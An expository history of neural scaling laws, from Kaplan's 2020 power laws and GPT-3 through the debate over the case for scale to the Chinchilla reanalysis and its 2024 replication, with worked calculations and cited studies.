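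The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers. The type of network mattered more, since LSTMs, an older recurrent design, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, improved in parallel with loss on the web text.

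The compute law can be written as

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05,

with C in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats for 1 unit, 2.37 for 10, 2.11 for 100 and 1.88 for 1,000. As in the earlier worked example, which used the same exponent, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. In perplexity, the first of these steps is a fall of 25 percent, from 14.3 to 10.7.

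With a scaling exponent of about 0.05, each halving of the loss takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much compute. The philosopher Toby Ord later used exponents like this one to argue that the returns to scale are poor.

### Why the advice was to build larger models

The compute exponent is smaller than the other two because lowering the loss means increasing several quantities that each add to compute. Compute is proportional to the product of the model size, the number of tokens processed before each parameter adjustment (the batch) and the number of adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues found a power law linking each of these to the loss, with exponents of 0.076, 0.21 and 0.76. Lowering the loss by 10 percent therefore takes a model 4 times as large, a batch 1.65 times as large and 1.15 times as many adjustments. Together these require 7.6 times the compute, equivalent to an exponent of 0.052,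 which is close to the 0.050 they measured directly.

In this calculation, most of the extra compute goes into a larger model. In the experiments, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. With a billion times the compute, the model should be almost four million times as large and the text about 270 times as long. The researchers concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

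The researchers advised training a large model and stopping early, because larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. They estimated that stopping with the loss about 10 percent above its eventual level took 65 percent less compute than training a smaller model to within 2 percent of its limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that loss falls faster with data than with parameters, which seems to favour collecting more text. But that data law describes a model that is already large enough and trains until it stops improving, while the advice was to stop well before that point.

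Hestness and colleagues had found nearly the opposite relation between model size and data. In their word-prediction experiments, the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the amount of data, so a model twice as large needed 2.7 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues, who wanted to use compute efficiently, recommended only 1.3 times as much. The two groups were answering different questions, since Hestness's group at Baidu looked for the best model for a fixed dataset and ignored the compute needed for training. Still, the disagreement was large enough to justify caution, and in 2022 other researchers revised the recommended allocation towards more data.

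### Where the laws had to fail

Kaplan and colleagues also showed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If a developer follows their advice on using compute (C) efficiently, training data grows only as C^0.27. Under the data law, the loss can then fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). The compute law predicts a faster fall, C^(−0.05), so it must eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows.

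The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. The laws had to break down at or before this point. The researchers said these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because a small change in an exponent shifts the crossing point a lot. They conjectured that a model at the crossing point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

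According to the formula, halving the loss from 2.66 to 1.33 nats would take about a million petaflop/s-days, a hundred times the compute at the crossing point. The million-fold figure describes the slope of the curve within the range of the experiments, and is not evidence that this much compute would actually bring the loss down to 1.33 nats.

### GPT-3 as a test

OpenAI soon tested the extrapolation with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which described the model, credits co-authors Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving and with using scaling laws to help decide its size and data. Training used 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

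GPT-3's design followed the advice to favour size over data. The model was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas RoBERTa-Large, a leading language model of 2019, was trained on more than 5,000, counting repeated text.

Brown and colleagues also trained seven models smaller than GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters, and found that the loss stayed close to a power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute. They reported "only a slight (if any) departure" from it, and allowed that the curve might bend a little. This was a success for the forecast but a weaker test of the predicted breakdown, because GPT-3 used about a third of the compute at which the curves were supposed to cross, a gap well within the uncertainty of that prediction.

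The loss forecast did not predict what GPT-3 would be able to do. Earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input, without changes to its parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

The contrast was sharpest in arithmetic. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10 percent of every other type of problem. GPT-3, trained with about 14 times the compute, solved 100 percent of two-digit additions, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about 25 percent of four-digit ones. Under the compute law, that much extra compute should lower the loss by only about 12 percent. Memorisation explains little of the improvement,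 since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. The scoring probably explains part of it, because partly correct answers got no credit. If errors in each digit are independent, raising the accuracy per digit from 70 to 95 percent raises the share of fully correct three-digit answers from 34 to 86 percent.

Critics had seen diminishing returns on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where a doubling of model size had recently gained only 1.5 percentage points. They took this as a sign that growing hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76 percent without any examples, 8 points above the previous record, and 86 percent when its input included a few examples of the format. The critics had extrapolated from one doubling on one benchmark, and had not allowed for a larger model making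 better use of its input.

Other abilities did not appear. GPT-3 performed at chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never restore a word spelled backwards. The scaling law predicted the average error well but gave almost no indication of which tasks would benefit. Kaplan and colleagues had expected something like this. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which is smooth and does not show which particular technologies are behind it.

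*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers who discussed GPT-3 at a workshop that autumn found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. Brown and colleagues were more guarded. They noted that pretraining gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and thought that scaling up prediction alone would probably hit limits. Their proposed additions included reinforcement learning, goals learned from people, and images.

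### Why the exponents are small

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. Theorists have since proposed several explanations, most of which trace the power law in the loss to some property of the data.

One account of scaling laws starts from the fact that language contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to a power of its rank. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) extend this law to everything a model could learn. They assume that the pattern of rank k occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α greater than 1, and that models learn common patterns first. The reducible loss is then the combined frequency of the patterns a model has not yet learned.

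A model can hardly learn a pattern that never occurs in its training data. With D examples, the patterns likely to occur are those with frequencies above about 1/D, which are the D^(1/α) most common. The combined frequency of the rest is proportional to D^(−(α−1)/α). If α is 1.1, this is D^(−0.09), close to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for data. On this account, ten times the data lets the model learn about eight times as many patterns, but the reducible loss falls by only 19 percent because the new patterns are rarer than those already learned.

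The redundancy account uses kernel regression, a simpler kind of learning in which a program fits a weighted combination of fixed features. Statisticians can break down the variation in a dataset into independent directions and rank them by how much of the variation each contains. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that training fits the directions with the most variation first and uses the weaker ones only to explain what is left over.

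If the variation tails off as a power law, the error also falls as a power law. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) derives the exponent 2s/(2s + 1/β), where β measures how steeply the variation tails off, 1/β is the redundancy of the data, and s is a constant that in analyses of this type usually describes the smoothness of the function to be learned. If s is 1, a redundancy of 2 gives an exponent of 0.5, and a redundancy of 18 gives 0.1.

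A third explanation is geometric. Kaplan and colleagues noted that in some simpler models the exponent is very roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. Suppose a program predicts each new case from the nearest example in its training data. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many on a flat surface and about a million times as many in twenty dimensions. In this explanation, the relevant dimension is the number of ways in which the data really vary, which is hard to measure independently. It cannot simply be the size of the input, because Hestness and colleagues found much larger exponents for images than for text, even though an image contains far more numbers than a short sentence.

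These explanations are hard to verify. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) accepts that power laws in data produce power laws in the error of kernel regression, but doubts how well such models represent language modelling. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that existing derivations probably cannot explain the full variety of measured exponents, and that nobody seemed to have derived the compute law. Zou and colleagues have since derived one, but had to assume that a model learns each pattern almost independently of the others.

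The best evidence so far comes from a theory that predicts exponents in advance. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measure how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens in a text collection weakens with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer. From these they calculate the data exponent with no adjustable constants. The results closely matched the curves of language models they trained from scratch on a collection of simple stories and on one of Wikipedia articles. The theory covers only the data law, but predicting an exponent is much harder than explaining one that is already known.

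### What could change the exponent

Whether an improvement lowers the curve or steepens it matters a great deal. With a compute exponent of 0.05, a method that lowers the whole curve by 5 percent has the same effect as using 2.8 times the compute at every scale, but halving the loss still takes a million times as much compute. Raising the exponent to 0.06 would cut that to about 100,000 times, and the advantage would grow with every further increase in compute.

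The accounts based on data imply that developers who want steeper curves should change their data. In Zou and colleagues' theory, pruning a dataset so that rare patterns make up less of it raises the exponent. A better architecture, in the same theory, can steepen the law for model size but not the one for data, which agrees with what Hestness and colleagues saw when they changed the network. Bi and Calhoun expect faster returns from data with less redundancy, while reversibly re-encoding the same data should, within limits, leave the exponent unchanged. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) points instead to the features a network has developed by the end of training. If that is right, the way a network learns could also affect the slope.

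*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) disputes all of this, proposing that general mechanisms fix the exponents and that changes to data or architecture alter only the coefficients, which set the height of the curve. One such mechanism is the softmax, the last step in a language model, which turns scores into probabilities. It responds more and more slowly as a prediction approaches certainty, which produces an exponent of 1/3 when training is incomplete.

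Hestness and colleagues' results seem to contradict the universality hypothesis, since they found a loss exponent of 0.35 for images and 0.066 for words. Part of that gap may come from the fitting, because text has a substantial irreducible loss, and leaving it out of the formula makes the exponent look smaller than it is. A cleaner test would be to filter a dataset, train models on larger and larger samples of it, and allow for the irreducible loss when fitting the curve. The heavy-tailed account predicts that filtering would make the curve steeper, while the universality hypothesis predicts that it would lower the curve without changing its slope. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had already recommended studying how data filtering affects the exponent.

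## 2020 to 2023: how the laws became a case for scale

GPT-3's loss came out close to the curve that OpenAI's researchers had extrapolated, and within two years many people in AI were treating such curves as a reason to buy more compute. A formula relating loss to compute is not an argument for spending money, though. That argument, the case for scale, needs four premises:

1. The curve continues, so that more compute keeps lowering the loss at roughly the measured rate.
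2. Lower loss brings useful ability.
3. The value of that ability outgrows its cost.
4. No cheaper route leads to the same ability.

### What the laws and Sutton's essay support

Loss followed the scaling curve over the range that experiments covered, though Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to fail not far beyond GPT-3's scale. GPT-3 provided some evidence that lower loss brings useful abilities, but nobody could predict which abilities would appear.

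Neither Sutton nor the scaling laws address how much a better model is worth. Each further cut in loss multiplies the cost, so whether a larger model is worth building depends on how much more people will pay for it. Suppose a model costs $5 million to train and earns $50 million. If every tenfold increase in compute also multiplies earnings by ten, each larger model is worth building. If it only triples them, the next model costs $50 million and earns $150 million, which is still profitable, but the one after that costs $500 million and earns $450 million. The scaling law is the same in both cases. The claim that value keeps pace with cost is a separate one about the economy, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made it explicitly in 2025.

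Sutton's argument counts against only some of the cheaper alternatives to scale. If he is right, developers should not expect to save money in the long run by encoding expert knowledge. They could still look for better general algorithms, improve their data, or wait for cheaper chips, whereas the case for scale calls for buying computing power now.

### Convictions that came before the curves

Some of the people who produced the scaling laws already believed in scale. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 who later co-founded Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It covered robotics and game-playing systems as well as language models, and Amodei considers it basically the same as the bitter lesson. He also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, and since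 that was in June 2018, the document may be a year younger than he thinks. Either way, it predates Sutton's essay. Despite its name, the hypothesis is not only about compute. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, he lists seven things that matter, including the quality and distribution of the data as well as the amount of compute.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in the summer of 2019 that a network given compute and data "will do amazing things", and compared the work to alchemy. Around the same time, he named three ingredients of success: data, compute, and the conviction that combining them would work. The 2020 scaling curves confirmed what Amodei and Sutskever already believed and allowed them to budget for it.

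Both of Sutskever's remarks appear in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), the essay that did most to set out the case for scale in public. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, wrote it in response to GPT-3; it is dated 28 May 2020 and was later extended. Branwen had expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and they had not bent. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict varied data well.

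The essay's most important argument links loss to ability. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces this to about 5 bits, learning words reduces it to between 3 and 4, and at 1 to 2 bits the output sounds human for a few sentences. People need about 0.7. Branwen argued that the remaining gap contains nearly everything that matters, because the model has already learned the easy regularities and only facts, causes and reasoning are left. For example, a model that picks "he" or "she" at random for a woman called Janelle needs one extra bit. Averaged over a sentence of some 70 characters, this raises the loss by only about 0.014 bits per character, though every reader would notice the mistake.

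If this is right, diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in ability, since the last small reductions may add the most ability. This is a plausible answer to the flat curve, but it can't be used to predict how much ability a given reduction in loss will add. Branwen admitted that he had never found the argument convincing before GPT-3, knew of nobody who had predicted when such abilities would appear, and did not know what a further fall in loss would bring.

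One of his figures was also wrong. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that the loss had roughly halved. But the 3.3 is in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of 10, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so the loss fell by about 25 percent. The correction does not hurt his argument much, because if a smaller fall in loss produced the same new abilities, each reduction in loss mattered more than he supposed.

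### From a minority view to a slogan

Branwen thought it unlikely that the argument would lead many organisations to change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He said DeepMind held a weaker hypothesis, that researchers must find the right algorithms for one part of intelligence after another before scaling them. On 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he noted that nobody else had yet trained a comparable model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG.

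Branwen's forecast failed within about eighteen months. By May 2022, when he looked back in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one to the public, and DeepMind and Google Brain were both prioritising scale. He complained that researchers who had dismissed scaling now called it boringly obvious.

That same month DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. On 14 May Nando de Freitas, one of DeepMind's lead researchers, replied on Twitter to a critical opinion piece. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote, in a thread quoted in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In the next sentence, which is less famous,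 he listed what remained to be done, including more efficient use of compute, smarter memory and innovative data as well as bigger models.

Others objected at once. The Decoder's *Scaling Uber Alles* reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, saw several obstacles that nobody knew how to overcome. Gary Marcus called the view "scaling-über-alles", and later that year wrote that people now generally called it scaling maximalism. He conceded that it was extremely popular, largely because bigger models had, "so far", kept doing more impressive things.

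Sutton's essay was spreading in much the same way, often without its comparison between two kinds of method. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, Cook (2025) describes finding the phrase "bitter lesson" in an article about the language model Grok 3, following a link to an earlier article about GPT-4, and only then reaching the original essay. He had to read past its opening sentence to learn what general methods were supposed to be better than. Rogers distinguishes a "soft" reading, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. By 2026 the essay had reached economics teaching. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) is a post by an economist preparing a class on it.

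*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that many developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major investment decisions because the laws are so regular. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. By the time it was published, OpenAI had announced plans to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure, and Meta $65 billion.

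Bengio and colleagues address the weakest premise in the case for scale, warning that scaling laws predict technical measures and not what a model is worth to its users. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvement was consistent with the laws. A developer can thus achieve the predicted fall in loss and still decide that the product is not worth running.

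*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, between two ages of research. The Decoder (2025) reported his clarification that scaling would continue to bring improvements, although something important would still be missing.

### A warning about cost

In July 2020, two months after Branwen's essay, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues looked at the growth of compute and drew the opposite conclusion. For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), they collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation, and the recognition of names in text. Neil Thompson also led the later study of chess, Go and weather forecasting.

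They began with a theoretical argument about networks that have more parameters than training examples. In these networks, the number of parameters must grow along with the data, so training compute grows at least as the square of the data. In the best case that statistical theory allows, halving the error takes four times the data and so sixteen times the compute, which means compute grows as the fourth power of performance.

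Real systems did worse. On ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, compute grew as the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. The 95 percent interval was wide, running from the 7th power to nearly the 14th, or from about 130 to about 15,000 times as much compute. For object detection, the estimated power was around 50.

Thompson and colleagues used these slopes to estimate the cost of further progress. Cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5 to 5 percent would cost about $100 billion on a power law, or $10¹⁹ on an exponential curve, which fitted the data roughly as well. They offered these figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, not as sums they expected anyone to pay. But they concluded that progress along current lines was quickly becoming unsustainable, and that computational limits would soon constrain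 the field.

The object detection forecast was much too pessimistic. The best systems had an error of 46.7 percent on the COCO benchmark in 2020 and about 34 percent by 2023. Under the fitted power law, that improvement should have taken roughly three million times the compute, far more than any developer had used for any model. Much of the miss came from estimating the slopes by comparing published systems that differed in design, data and training, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had varied the scale of one design. When a field spends a lot more on hardware for small gains over a few years, such a comparison yields a huge exponent, which no longer holds once someone finds a better method.

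The broader warning was right that costs would rise steeply. Branwen put the training cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million, and Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading model in early 2026 at around $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. But companies paid, so cost had not stopped progress in the way Thompson and colleagues feared. Better algorithms also improved efficiency by an estimated factor of 2 to 6 a year, the sort of help they had said would be necessary.

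Another doubt was whether lower loss would make models more capable. In *Larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptic in the same online circles as Branwen accepted for the sake of argument that loss would keep falling, but still expected future models to be no smarter than GPT-3 in any important way, and little to come of their abstract reasoning. This was wrong, as by 2025 leading systems had achieved gold-medal scores on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, although later stages of training and longer reasoning contributed to this as well as larger models.

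### Emergent abilities

In 2022 the prospect of new abilities made scaling more attractive. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger models have. Nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a typical task, accuracy stays at the level of random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it. Wei and colleagues asked whether further scaling might produce more of these abilities.

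Emergence made the case for scale more exciting and harder to refute, because a larger model might be able to do what the current one cannot. But it also made it harder for developers to decide whether to pay for a larger model, since the loss curve no longer showed which abilities they would get.

In 2023, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage created by the way researchers scored the tasks. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, a score that gives no credit for partly correct answers can jump while the accuracy on each token improves steadily. When they replaced all-or-nothing scores with smooth measures, the claimed jumps largely disappeared.

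The reply explains why many jumps look sharp, but the jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with nine of its ten digits right. To forecast when a model will become useful, a developer also has to know in advance which smooth measure to follow and how it translates into success at the task. Sudden gains can also have causes other than scale. Bengio and colleagues mention that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. They report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this literature, still has a section on whether emergent abilities exist.

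### What researchers believed

The best evidence of what researchers believed comes from a survey conducted in May and June 2022, around the time de Freitas declared the game over. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree.

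One statement was a strong version of the bitter lesson, that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents predicted that 47 percent would agree, but 17 percent did. This was the largest gap in the survey between predicted and actual agreement.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted to agree |
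|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 74% | under 59% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

About half the respondents also thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and about half thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. Yet 57 percent regarded recent large-scale models as significant steps towards AGI. Many researchers evidently thought that scale was producing progress but would not be enough. The survey's wording allowed for both views, since a person could reject the claim that scale would solve "practically any important problem" and still think a larger model worth the money.

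The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those who qualified. Of these, 58 percent were American, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main association, and 73 percent worked in academia. More than a third had heard about the survey through Twitter. Michael and colleagues think Twitter users were probably overrepresented, and suggest that the public discussion of scaling did not reflect what the whole community believed. The survey is much weaker evidence about the companies that were paying for large models.

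A second study, *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024), randomly sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five aspects of Sutton's argument, such as preferring learning to hand engineering and using methods that improve with more computation. The scores on those two aspects rose over the whole period, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for preferring search to hand-written rules did not rise similarly.

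Much of that rise came before Sutton published his essay in March 2019, so the essay described a change already under way in computer vision and cannot have caused most of it. Yousefi and Collins also found that papers closer to the bitter lesson received more citations in most years. But the overall score explained at most 17 percent of the variation in citations, in 2015, and almost none in 2021.

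No human experts checked the scores, and abstracts leave out a great deal. The three models' scores agreed fairly well on four of the aspects but hardly at all on the fifth, a preference for fundamental principles of computation. The instructions to the models also named deep learning as an example of the learning and generality that should score highly, so the rising scores partly reflect vision researchers' adoption of deep learning. They do not measure how many of those researchers thought ever greater spending was justified.

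### Why the reading spread

People sometimes call the spread of the case for scale memetic, meaning that the argument spread because it is easy to remember and rewarding to repeat. True ideas can spread this way too, so showing that a belief is catchy does not refute it.

"Scale is all you need" is clearly catchy, and it fits on a slide, whereas explaining the four premises takes a page and listing the exponents takes a table. Cook's route to Sutton's essay and the hard reading that Rogers describes are both examples of the phrase spreading without its qualifications. The survey is also consistent with the slogan's influence, since repeating a slogan can make a minority opinion look common. These are only illustrations, and nobody has measured how many people came to believe in scale because of a slogan.

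Straight lines on logarithmic charts may have strengthened the case for scale, because they look like steady progress and hide how the cost multiplies. Researchers noticed the temptation to extrapolate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joked that extrapolating from GPT-3 put the answer to life, the universe and everything at 4.398 trillion parameters, and Branwen wrote of OpenAI's trust in "the God of Straight Lines On Graphs". Whether the charts misled anyone is conjecture, but an experiment could test it by showing investors the same results on logarithmic and linear axes and asking how much they would spend.

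There is circumstantial evidence that commercial interest helped spread the belief in scale. Companies that sell chips or rent out data centres gain when others believe in scale, and a laboratory that needs billions of dollars has a strong incentive to say that spending them will work. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 so that it could take investment, and Branwen described its plan as a cycle in which impressive models would bring in the money for larger ones. In the survey, researchers who thought private firms had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale, but this is only weak evidence about why other researchers believed in scale. Commercial interest probably explains how strongly companies promoted the argument for scale better than it explains the argument's origin, since Amodei's document was older than OpenAI's for-profit arm.

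Successful prediction is the explanation with the best evidence. The extrapolated curve held for GPT-3, and the model's new abilities surprised even people who had followed the subject closely. Branwen wrote that the result had changed his mind. The timing also fits, since other laboratories began building similar models after GPT-3, not after "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019 or the first scaling laws in 2017. GPT-3 confirmed that the curve continued and, less precisely, that loss was linked to ability. It did not test whether more spending would always be worthwhile, though some people went on to conclude that it would.

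They did not need that premise at first, because the early bets were small. Branwen thought $10 million to $100 million would pay for a model with trillions of parameters. A company that saw a one in ten chance of a product worth $1 billion could reasonably spend close to $100 million while doubting most of the argument. He thought OpenAI had even less to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's approach. At $10 billion for a training run, the same odds require a product worth $100 billion. Amodei has believed in scale for longer than almost anyone, but Fortune (2026) reported in February that he said Anthropic spends more cautiously than its rivals because even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

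## 2022 to 2024: the fitted curves are corrected

By early 2022, several developers had followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most of their extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Yet both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text, about as much as GPT-3. In March 2022 a team at DeepMind concluded that all three models were much too large for the compute used to train them.

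### Three estimates of the best model size

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated in three ways how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data. The first was to train models of many sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. The second was to fix nine compute budgets and try a range of model sizes at each. For each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size. The third was to fit a single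 formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculate the best division from it.

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each amount of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Valleys at nine fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make both the model and the text about three times as large.

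To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and more than four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla's loss on a collection of web pages was only 3.5 percent lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run because it was smaller.

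The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and split text into tokens slightly differently, and its larger training set was more likely to include passages from the tests. In a cleaner test at a much smaller scale, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion at equal compute. The evidence that Gopher was too large is therefore strong, but the change in size may not account for all of Chinchilla's lead.

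### The formula and the best split

The fitted formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where a and b are now the exponents for model size (N) and data (D). The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Adding parameters reduces only A/N^a, and adding text reduces only B/D^b.

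The best split follows from a small trade. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 percent larger and trains it on 1 percent less text, so that compute, 6ND, stays the same. The size term falls by about a percent of its value, and the data term rises by about b percent. At the best split the two changes cancel out, so that

a A/N^a = b B/D^b.

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b)).

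If a and b are equal, both exponents are 0.5, and the model and the text should grow at the same rate. Putting these results back into the formula makes the size term and the data term shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss is

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b)).

This exponent is 0.155 when calculated from the published constants before rounding. It is smaller than the exponents for model size and data, as in Kaplan and colleagues' laws.

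### A replication finds two errors

The formula suggested about 70 tokens per parameter for a model trained with Chinchilla's compute, whereas the other two methods suggested about 20, close to the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues traced the disagreement to fitting errors. They recovered data on 245 training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and refitted the formula without five outliers.

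The published constants did not fit these points well, for two reasons. The data exponent had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped before finding the best constants, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The original team confirmed this. The early stop explained why the published confidence interval for the growth of model size was so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

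Their corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The best model size then grows as C^0.51, and the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods. The exponent for reducible loss rises to 0.178.

### Fifty times or a million times

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times the compute with the published constants and 2^(1/0.178), or roughly 50, times with the corrected ones. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 implied that halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Most of the difference arises because their figure is for halving the total loss, not just the reducible part.

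At Chinchilla's scale, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 is irreducible and 0.16 reducible. Fifty times the compute would halve the reducible part, lowering the total loss by 4 percent, to about 1.90, and perplexity by 7.5 percent. No amount of compute could halve the total, because 0.99 nats is below the irreducible loss.

The smaller figure therefore does not mean that progress takes less compute than Kaplan and colleagues had thought. Their law predicts that fifty times the compute lowers the total loss by 18 percent at any scale. The corrected formula gives a similar reduction, 15 percent, when starting from about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is within the range of their experiments. At Chinchilla's scale it gives only 4 percent, because most of the remaining loss is irreducible.

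In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to generate artificial results for models as small as Kaplan's. They counted compute as Kaplan had and fitted a power law with no floor on the loss. The exponent came out at 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's, although the formula's own exponent for reducible loss (the loss above the floor) is 0.155 or 0.178.

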